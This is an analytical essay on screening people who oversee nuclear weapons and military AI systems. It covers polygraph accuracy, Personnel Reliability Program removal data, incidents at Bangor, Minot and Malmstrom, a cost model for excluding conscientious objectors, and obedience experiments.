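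The committee considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. An examiner who lowers the threshold for failing someone catches more spies but also fails more loyal employees.

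| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| High | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the low threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail the test for every spy who does. With the high threshold, security staff have only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs.

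An accuracy index of 0.90 was generous, because the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data and thought that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy in real use. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An examiner can ask more precise questions about a known theft than about whether someone has ever given away a secret. People may also learn to control the signs that the polygraph records, and trained spies have the strongest reason to do so.

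The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. If agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation but never be the sole basis for action against the employee. The committee thought that the polygraph probably deters some misconduct and prompts some confessions, because people believe that it works. But officials who share this belief may neglect other precautions.

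The Energy Department kept the polygraph but later reduced the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This policy change provided no new measurement of the polygraph's accuracy. No later official review of similar depth appears to have overturned the 2003 findings.

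### How many people the nuclear programme removes

The PRP has no comparable public accuracy study, but outsiders have obtained figures on how many people it removes. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, first analysed them in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) and updated them to 1990 in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991).

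In 1975 the services decertified 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the programme, or 4.3%. The share reached 5% in 1978. By 1990 it had fallen to 2.9%, or 1,900 of 66,510 people.

Over those 16 years the services removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the removals. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits that might make someone unreliable, and 16% were for courts martial, criminal convictions or contempt for the law. Alcohol accounted for about 10% and negligence for 8%. The remaining 15%, about 10,000 people, lost their certification because of a poor attitude or lack of motivation. Some of them may have had moral doubts, but the totals do not separate them from people who were bored or lazy.

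The programme is now much smaller. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counted 10,603 certified people at the end of 2016, including 5,919 in the Air Force and 3,880 in the Navy. The number fell partly because the Air Force had moved its security forces, 36,464 people, to the separate Arming and Use of Force programme.

The most recent public removal rate appears to be more than 30 years old. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) put it at under 4% a year. The Department of Defense probably has newer rates, because it still requires annual reports from the services and has an official who compiles them and looks for trends.

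### Why a removal rate does not measure accuracy

Annual removal totals don't show whether screening removed the right people. Suppose two nuclear bases each have 1,000 certified people. At the first, 30 are unfit for duty, and commanders remove exactly those 30. At the second, 100 are unfit, and commanders remove ten of them along with 20 fit people. Both bases report a removal rate of 3%. To tell them apart, someone would have to find the 90 unfit people still on duty at the second base and show that the 20 fit people removed would have served well. Nobody can observe how those 20 would have done, because they lost their certification and no longer hold the post.

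The removal rate also depends on how strict commanders are. At one site in the early 1990s, GAO reviewed 54 personnel records and found that commanders had certified six people who had used drugs before joining. One had admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. The files did not explain why the commanders had accepted them. The Pentagon was then drafting a limit of six uses. A stricter new commander could have removed the man who had used marijuana, and so raised the removal rate, but nobody knows whether he was a danger to anyone.

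Abrams was right that the programme missed people, but the figures don't support his estimate of how many. From the 1,900 removals in 1990, he inferred that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. But the number present at one time depends on how long each unfit person goes unnoticed. If that takes three months on average, about 475 of the people whom the programme eventually removes are on duty at once, and if it takes two years, about 3,800 are. Unfit people whom nobody ever detects would add to either figure. Many of the 1,900 had also lost their posts for reasons other than instability.

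### Drugs, drink and deterrence

The figures support the claim that screening removes impaired people, since drug abuse alone led to nearly 20,000 removals. The share of impaired people that the programme found is harder to establish.

Figures on alcohol dependence allow a rough estimate of how well the PRP detected it. In a 1988 survey that Abrams cites, 6% of American military personnel reported being dependent on alcohol. If the same share of the PRP's 82,736 members were dependent, that would be about 5,000 people. The services removed an average of about 430 people a year for alcohol, so removing 5,000 would have taken more than ten years. The true number was probably lower, because screening presumably kept many drinkers out of nuclear posts to begin with. But unless it was far lower, the programme was not finding most of them.

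Drug testing provides the best evidence for deterrence. In 1980, 27% of military personnel surveyed had used drugs in the previous 30 days. The services adopted widespread urine tests and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. In 1988, only 9% reported any use, even though that survey covered the previous 12 months. Abrams thinks the tests and the policy almost certainly caused this decline, and that they were also the main reason for the fall in PRP removals.

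Part of the drop may reflect people admitting less, even in a survey. But testing probably did change behaviour, since earlier surveys had found similar rates of drug use among young civilians and young service members, while in 1985 the civilians used drugs about twice as often. Alcohol dependence stayed roughly constant over the same period, even though average drinking fell by about a third.

Drug tests deter people because anyone may have to take one, the result is fairly reliable and everybody knows the penalty. Random breath tests for swarm supervisors at the start of a shift would have the same advantages. But no test of similar quality can detect whether an overseer would take a bribe.

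### What colleagues knew at Bangor

Between January 1989 and January 1990, four PRP-certified men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State committed suicide or were accused of killing others. An 18-year-old Marine shot himself on duty in a guard tower. A missile technician on the submarine *Alaska* suffocated an elderly couple in their home. Police arrested a reserve commander, who had once led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed two people to death. A technician on another submarine shot dead two shipmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. About 1,000 people at the base were certified, and Abrams reports that recent reviews had given no reason to revoke the certification of any of these four men.

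None of the four is known to have misused a nuclear weapon. In two cases, colleagues had seen warning signs. The Marine had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to GAO, others did not report it because he was always "joking around". Shipmates of the technician who shot three people knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem with killing, but none of this reached his supervisors. The Navy concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

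The warning signs look more decisive in hindsight than they could have at the time. Hardly any of the many young sailors who drink too much and boast commit murder. A commander who decertified everyone who did so would wrongly remove many reliable people, as with the 199 wrongly flagged overseers. But an unauthorised handgun together with talk of killing was reason enough to suspend the man and investigate, and the programme allowed both.

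A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem from colleagues' reports. The Pentagon was then revising its rules to make such reporting an explicit duty. Two later incidents among missile crews suggest that the new duty had less effect than the Pentagon hoped.

### Three officers asleep at Minot

On 12 July 2008, three missile officers at a facility run from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while they were supposed to be watching classified devices containing launch codes. The codes were out of date, so investigators found that security had not suffered. The Air Force decertified the three, a captain and two lieutenants, and discharged them a year later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

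Public accounts of the lapse do not mention drink, drugs or disloyalty. A background investigation or an interview about attitudes would probably not have predicted it, because almost anyone can fall asleep on a long shift. Limits on working hours and an alarm that requires a response every few minutes would be more promising. They would suit someone overseeing a drone swarm at night just as well.

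The three officers also illustrate another weakness of the removal figures. The Air Force took away their certification after the failure, but in an annual total their removals can't be distinguished from those of people whom a commander caught before they failed.

### Cheating at Malmstrom

In 2013, Air Force investigators examined alleged drug activity by several officers, including three launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. On the officers' phones, they found answers to the missile crews' regular knowledge tests. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports that the resulting inquiry implicated about half the base's launch officers. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, and the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* gives the number implicated as 91.

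ABC News' *9 Air Force Commanders Fired for Cheating Scandal* (2014) reported that the cheating may have gone on from November 2011 to November 2013, with a ring of four officers behind it. Under the PRP, each launch officer had a duty to report on colleagues. Yet Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, wrote that 79 had cheated or had known about the cheating without reporting it. The cheating might have continued if the drug inquiry had not led investigators to the phones.

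Screening looks for individuals who differ from their colleagues, but the officers who cheated at Malmstrom were not unusual. Nearly a hundred lieutenants and captains were involved, and the Air Force is unlikely to have sent that many unusually dishonest officers to one base by chance. The investigators put much of the blame on the tests and on the officers' superiors. Crews believed that only perfect scores led to promotion. Leaders pressed them for high marks and demanded integrity while tacitly condoning some bending of the rules, although no commander had taken part in the cheating or known of its specific forms. General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force scandal* that leaders imposed "unrelenting testing and inspections" in the hope of eliminating all human error.

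The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions at the base, and the wing commander resigned. A year later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reported that 16 of the officers involved had lost pay and received a reprimand, while most of the others had received milder administrative action.

The incident also shows that official reviews can miss misconduct. PBS noted that one rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional" in 2013, the last year of the cheating.

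### Inspections and the changes of 2014

The scandal led the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, to order two reviews of the nuclear forces in February 2014, one by the Pentagon and one by outsiders. GAO reports that the reviews found the reliability programmes overly complex and burdensome. Frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more concerned with preparing for inspectors than with making sure their people were reliable.

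Even after the Pentagon dropped much of the required paperwork, the outside reviewers met no commander who had told his staff to stop producing it. Most commanders admitted that it protected them against inspectors but added nothing to their confidence in their people. At some units, screening rejected 40% to 50% of the people the services sent to fill posts, and each rejection could leave a post empty for another two or three months. A service that copied the programme for AI overseers could end up with the same excess paperwork and unfilled posts.

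Fear had also made it harder for commanders to learn about problems. Inspectors could fail a whole unit for one person's slip, so leaders treated small errors as major ones, and people had good reason to hide them. Units recorded many of their difficulties in self-assessments, but GAO says many senior leaders never learned of the conclusions. The judge in Tilley's case had likewise said that officers will not disclose moral doubts if they expect punishment.

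The Air Force replaced percentage scores on the missile tests with pass/fail grades, so that crews no longer needed perfect marks to advance. It also moved some of the administrative work of screening to a central office. Inspectors of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) now spend less time on records and more on asking staff what they know and how they would handle a hypothetical case.

The Pentagon divided the reviews' recommendations into 247 items and had closed 77 of them by April 2017. Officials expected to need about 15 years, until around 2030, to carry out most of the recommendations and measure whether they had worked. Less paperwork may give commanders more time to pay attention to their crews, but they still won't know how many of the people they remove would have failed.

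### Failures that never happened

Defenders of the nuclear programme reply that its successes leave no record. If a commander removes a lieutenant who would have sabotaged a missile two years later, the annual report lists one more removal, and nobody learns that it prevented sabotage. Cheats and sleepers, by contrast, make the news. When Abrams first publicised his figures in 1985, a Pentagon spokesman said the military was satisfied with the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). The 2014 reviews, though critical, concluded that the United States had a "safe, secure, and effective nuclear deterrent", as Hagel wrote in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (2014).

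In more than 60 years of the American screening programme, no American crew is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. But those crews also worked under the two-person rule, and for most weapons they needed codes they did not hold. These safeguards could have produced the same result with much weaker screening. According to Abrams, Britain in 1991 used no special screening for its nuclear personnel beyond the normal procedures for military service, and no British crew is known to have launched a weapon either. Britain had far fewer weapons and crews, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to credit the American record to screening alone.

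Invisible successes, the failures that screening prevented without anyone knowing, are also a poor argument for any particular screening design. A defender could use them to justify credit checks, polygraphs or a positive-attitude test equally well, and would never have to give up any of them.

A service could get better evidence on ordinary failures by screening people as they enter lower-risk posts, such as supervising unarmed drones, and sealing the results unless they reveal an urgent danger. After three years, it could compare the results with arrests, drinking problems, unsafe conduct and performance in the simulator. If the people the screen flagged did no worse than the rest, the service would have a strong reason to change the screen before using it on people who oversee armed swarms.

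No such trial could settle the claim about betrayal. If one overseer in 10,000 would deliberately misuse their weapons, a force of 2,000 has about an 80% chance of containing no such person, with or without screening. Several years without a betrayal would therefore be almost no evidence that screening prevents it. A service has better reason to rely on limits to what one person can do alone than on screening to guard against betrayal.

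Nearly all the evidence on the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program also comes from peacetime. By 1990 the Pentagon's rules described it as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war, but AI overseers already work in wars.

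## Whether excluding objectors makes oversight safer

Screening is bad at identifying future traitors, but people who state a moral objection have already identified themselves. If a service excludes them, the remaining overseers will probably block fewer valid attacks. They may also catch fewer wrongful ones, and catching those is the reason for having an overseer. Whether exclusion makes oversight safer depends on how much the number of each kind of mistake changes and how much harm each mistake does.

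### Counting both kinds of mistake

Let w be the share of proposed actions that are wrongful. When the objectors leave, the share of valid proposals that overseers reject falls by b, and the share of wrongful proposals that they catch falls by a. Since a fraction 1 − w of all proposals are valid, exclusion avoids b(1 − w) wrongful vetoes per proposal and adds aw wrongful approvals. If a wrongful veto costs V and a wrongful approval costs A, exclusion helps only if

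b(1 − w)V > awA

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 10,000 proposed attacks are wrongful and the other 9,800 are valid. If excluding objectors lowers the share of valid attacks that overseers block by 2 percentage points, 196 more valid attacks go ahead. If it also lowers the share of wrongful attacks they block by 10 points, 20 more wrongful attacks go ahead. Exclusion is then worthwhile only if approving a wrongful attack is less than 9.8 times as bad as blocking a valid one (196 ÷ 20).

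The assumed 10-point fall is generous to the objectors. If two of the ten officers in a cell are objectors and all ten share the work equally, replacing the two with ordinary officers lowers the cell's catch rate from 50% to 40% only if the objectors were catching 90% of wrongful targets and their colleagues 40%. If the objectors caught only 50%, replacing them would add 4 wrongful approvals instead of 20, and the break-even figure would rise from 9.8 to 49. The number of objectors doesn't affect the break-even figure, because having twice as many doubles both effects.

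An officer who refuses a whole class of strikes without looking at them rejects valid and wrongful ones at the same rate, so a equals b. If 2% of proposals are wrongful, the break-even figure is again 49, which is a strong reason to take her off those strikes. But if one in five proposed strikes on family homes is wrongful, the figure for that class is only 4, and her blanket refusal could do more good than harm.

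### Error rates and costs

The table keeps the invented 2-point and 10-point effects and changes only the share of wrongful proposals, again for 10,000 proposals.

| Wrongful proposals | Wrongful vetoes avoided | Wrongful approvals added | Exclusion pays if one wrongful approval is less bad than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 5 | 39.8 wrongful vetoes |
| 2% | 196 | 20 | 9.8 wrongful vetoes |
| 5% | 190 | 50 | 3.8 wrongful vetoes |
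| 10% | 180 | 100 | 1.8 wrongful vetoes |
| 20% | 160 | 200 | 0.8 wrongful vetoes |

More accurate software therefore strengthens the case for exclusion, if nothing else changes. But automation bias makes people check less carefully when errors are rare, so the quality of oversight would probably change too. If objectors resisted this bias better than their colleagues, which nobody has tested, a would rise as w fell.

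The harm done by wrongful vetoes and wrongful approvals varies at least as much as the error rates. If an officer wrongly vetoes a strike on a radar site, the squadron may be able to hit it the next day, and a service could reasonably regard one bombed family home as worse than 20 such delays. Given the numbers above, that service should keep its objectors. On a warship, a wrongful veto may kill 200 sailors and a wrongful approval may bring down an airliner with 290 people on board. Those harms are similar in size, so excluding objectors would make oversight safer at any of the first four error rates in the table.

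In slow posts, a commander who reviews vetoes can weaken the case for excluding objectors. If he reverses 80% of the wrongful vetoes and 20% of the correct ones, excluding objectors avoids only 39 wrongful vetoes and adds 16 wrongful approvals, and the break-even figure drops from 9.8 to about 2.5. His review helps only because he is right more often than wrong. If he reversed every veto to keep the queue moving, the objectors would have no effect.

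For a weapon with a human on the loop, excluding objectors may even raise the catch rate. Replacing an objector who freezes or leaves the console would raise it, so exclusion could only help in that case. Excluding an objector who stays at the console but presses the stop button too readily involves the same trade-off as excluding an officer who approves targets.

### A launch crew with one order

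A missile crew won't receive thousands of launch orders, so nobody can average its mistakes over a year. The same inequality applies if w is the chance that a single authenticated order is wrongful.

The main difference is that the crew can check only that an order is genuine. They can't see the evidence of an attack or the president's reasons. An objector is therefore about as likely to refuse a justified order as a wrongful one. If one order in 100 would be wrongful, excluding her does more good than harm unless a wrongful launch is at least 99 times as bad as refusing a justified order.

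Someone who believes that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong sets w at 100%, so excluding objectors can never help. Someone who believes in deterrence sets w low, and also worries that an enemy who expected crews to refuse orders might be more willing to attack in the first place. They disagree about nuclear weapons, so better data on officers would not settle the matter. In a targeting cell, by contrast, officers can examine the evidence behind each proposal, so a and b can differ and could be measured.

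### Objectors who keep quiet

The calculation so far assumes that every objector leaves, but a service can exclude only those it knows about. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 overseers have a moral objection to some part of the work. Of those 100, 80 would disclose it if they stood to lose only the posting, and 20 would if they stood to lose their careers.

If the service moves objectors without penalty, 80 leave and 20 remain among the other 900, about 2% of the overseers still in post. If it ends their careers, 20 leave and 80 remain, about 8%. Those who speak up at the cost of a career are probably the most candid or have the least to lose, while those who stay have shown that they will hide something important from their commander.

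If hidden objectors behave at the console exactly as open ones would, concealment makes exclusion less effective but doesn't change whether it is worthwhile. Under the career penalty, exclusion avoids 39 wrongful vetoes instead of 196 and adds 4 wrongful approvals instead of 20, so the ratio of vetoes avoided to approvals added is still 9.8.

Two other effects of the penalty do change the answer. First, it may silence officers who have no moral objection but worry that a question about old imagery will sound like one. If their caution lowers the whole cell's catch rate by 5 percentage points, it adds 10 wrongful approvals to the 4 already counted, and the break-even figure falls to 2.8. Second, the penalty leaves most of the wrongful vetoes in place and makes them unpredictable, because a commander can't assign work around objections he doesn't know about. A service that keeps known objectors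 and assigns their work carefully might have fewer wrongful vetoes than one that punishes disclosure.

No study appears to have measured how the penalty for disclosure affects how often people disclose. In Tilley's case, the US Claims Court (1989) gave a plausible reason to expect concealment but did not estimate how often it occurs.

### What the obedience experiments measured

An overseer has to notice that a target is wrong and then act on it, possibly against pressure from a superior. If officers notice half of all wrongful targets and act on 80% of those, they stop 40%. An objector who also notices half but always acts stops 50%. Her greater willingness to act would by itself give her a 10-point advantage, much less than the 50 points the first example required. Experiments on obedience are mainly relevant to whether overseers act on what they notice.

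Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory. The experimenter told each man to give another volunteer in the next room a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, from 15 up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other volunteer was an actor, who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon stopped answering. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter gave him up to four increasingly firm instructions to go on. Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300.

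The 65% rate comes from only 40 men, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. The rate also depended heavily on the arrangement of the room. According to Scientific American, almost everyone went to 450 volts in a pilot version where the victim gave no feedback, but 40% did when they sat beside him. The situation of an officer who approves a strike from another continent is closer to the pilot version.

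Later researchers have mostly used milder procedures. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. Twenty-eight of his 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 at the same point in one of Milgram's versions. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered people to make increasingly hostile remarks to someone who was failing a test, and only 30% obeyed to the end. Obedience is common in these experiments, but the rate found in one task can't be assumed to hold in another.

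A hospital study is closer to military work because its participants were professionals on duty. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how an unknown doctor telephoned nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unauthorised drug. Of the 22 nurses, 21 were about to do so when a hidden observer stopped them. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the study with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The samples are tiny, but the contrast suggests that knowledge and the chance to consult colleagues may matter more than a firm character.

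Refusal can also spread. In a later version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants quit, and only 4 of 40 people then continued to the end. If objectors influence their colleagues like this, excluding them would lower the catch rate by more than their own share of the work.

None of these experiments can show whether excluding objectors has a net benefit, because refusing was always the right answer. They provide evidence about a, the loss of catches, but not about b, the valid actions that a firm refuser would also have blocked.

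### Personality and obedience

Reliability programmes look for dependable, well-adjusted people. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, give some reason to think that such people obey harmful orders more readily. They used a French experiment presented as the pilot of a television game show. A host urged members of the public to give a contestant shocks of up to 460 volts. In the standard version, 81% continued to the maximum. When a production assistant ran on stage and called the game immoral, 74% still did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

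About eight months later, researchers telephoned participants for what they said was an opinion poll, and 66 people answered a short personality questionnaire. Those who had given stronger shocks tended to be more conscientious (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more agreeable (0.26). Conscientiousness accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how strong a shock people gave (0.34 squared).

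People who placed themselves further to the left gave weaker shocks, with a correlation of 0.32. Women who had taken part in strikes, petitions or similar protests, or were willing to, also stopped earlier, but there was no such pattern among men. The result for women is based on 31 people and appeared only when the researchers split the sample, so it could well be due to chance. Even if it were real, a democratic government could hardly choose targeting officers by their politics.

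These correlations are a reason not to assume that a dependable officer will resist a bad order, but they don't support recruiting careless or disagreeable officers. In the game show, screams from behind a door made the harm obvious, whereas an officer reviewing targets has to detect it from old imagery and incomplete records. A conscientious officer may be more likely to check the date of an image. Conscientiousness could help her notice an error but make her less likely to act on it, and the experiment measured only the second effect.

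The finding may also not generalize. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) gave personality tests to 149 students in Amsterdam who had faced an unethical request, and found no significant differences between those who complied and those who didn't. Only 35 of them had refused or reported the request, so the study could have missed modest differences.

### Whether people do what they say

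In the Amsterdam experiment, a stern experimenter described a sensory deprivation study that had made earlier volunteers panic and hallucinate. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for the study, without mentioning the dangers. The next room had forms for reporting him anonymously to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the message without reporting him, 14% refused, and 9% reported him.

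The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4% said they would obey, 32% said they would refuse, and 64% said they would report the experimenter. People in general overestimate their readiness to resist, and learning how others behave doesn't seem to correct this. In a study described by Neuroscience News, people who had learned how many others obey in Milgram's experiment still didn't expect to give significantly stronger shocks themselves.

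A commander, however, has to compare individuals, and the Amsterdam study doesn't allow this comparison because no student both made a prediction and faced the request. If 96% of candidates say they would refuse and 24% do, the refusers may all come from the 96%, or candidates may refuse at the same rate whatever they predicted. No study appears to have recorded people's stated objections and then tested the same people under pressure. An officer's objection may be better evidence of what she would do than a student's prediction, since volunteering it at some risk to her career is harder than imagining behaving well, but this is only a reasonable guess, without data behind it.

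Surveys of soldiers come closer to the right population but measure only intentions. In June 2025, 750 American veterans and serving personnel answered a question about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44% would comply, 42% would refuse, and 14% chose "other", often adding conditions. Some said they would ask for more information, go absent or "become violently ill".

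Answers also depend on how the interviewer asks. In *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (The Conversation, 2025), researchers describe their separate survey of 818 serving troops, which asked a similar question. Of those who got it first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. The results are preliminary, but a 13-point gap from question order alone is a problem for screening by interview, because two commanders could question similar officers and report very different numbers of objectors.

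### An exercise that would supply the numbers

A service could measure a and b by planting wrongful targets in a realistic exercise and comparing teams. Before the exercise, officers would state any objections to researchers, who would keep the answers from their commanders. The researchers would then assign the officers to teams of five, some with one declared objector and some with none. Every team would review the same proposals, 2% of which would be planted errors, such as a school still labeled as a military site. Midway through, the team's real commander, by arrangement with the researchers, would order it to clear the queue by noon. The researchers would count the planted errors caught and the legitimate targets vetoed before and after that order, separately for objectors and their colleagues.

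Wrongful vetoes would be easy to measure because nearly every proposal is valid. The share of errors that officers catch would be harder to measure. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 planted errors in each group of teams, or about 20,000 proposals at a 2% error rate. Officers differ from one another, so a cautious plan would double that to about 40,000 proposals, which 40 officers in each group could review in five days at 200 a day. If the true difference were 2 points, the exercise would need about 25 times as many reviews, and no service is likely to pay for that. Planting errors at a higher rate would reduce the number of reviews needed, but officers who keep finding errors stay alert, so both groups would catch a larger share than they would in normal work.

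Estimating how many officers hide their objections requires a different method. Researchers could ask 1,000 officers to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully whether they have a moral objection to any part of the work. Nobody could tell from a "yes" whether that officer objects. About 500 officers will answer "yes" because of the coin, so a total of 550 implies that about 50 of the other 500 have an objection, or 10% overall. If only 20 of the 1,000 have told their commanders, about 80 are hiding an objection. Repeating this in units with different rules on transfer and promotion would show how much the penalty for objecting affects concealment, provided the units were otherwise similar.

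A serious weakness of using an exercise for this purpose is that nobody dies in it. An officer who would never approve a real strike on a family home may readily approve a simulated one, so the exercise could underestimate both her vetoes and her catches. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking officers for a second opinion on real proposals, without giving them power to decide, although the officers would still know that no life depended on their answer.

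Ministers and commanders must judge how serious each of the two mistakes is relative to the other, because no exercise can determine that. An exercise also cannot show the real share of wrongful proposals, because the researchers choose how many errors to plant. To estimate that share, a service would have to investigate a random sample of real proposals, including rejected ones and those nobody has complained about. If it investigated 500 and found 10 wrongful, the true share would probably be between about 1% and 3.6%. With the invented effects used here, the break-even figure could then be anywhere from about 5 to 18 wrongful vetoes.
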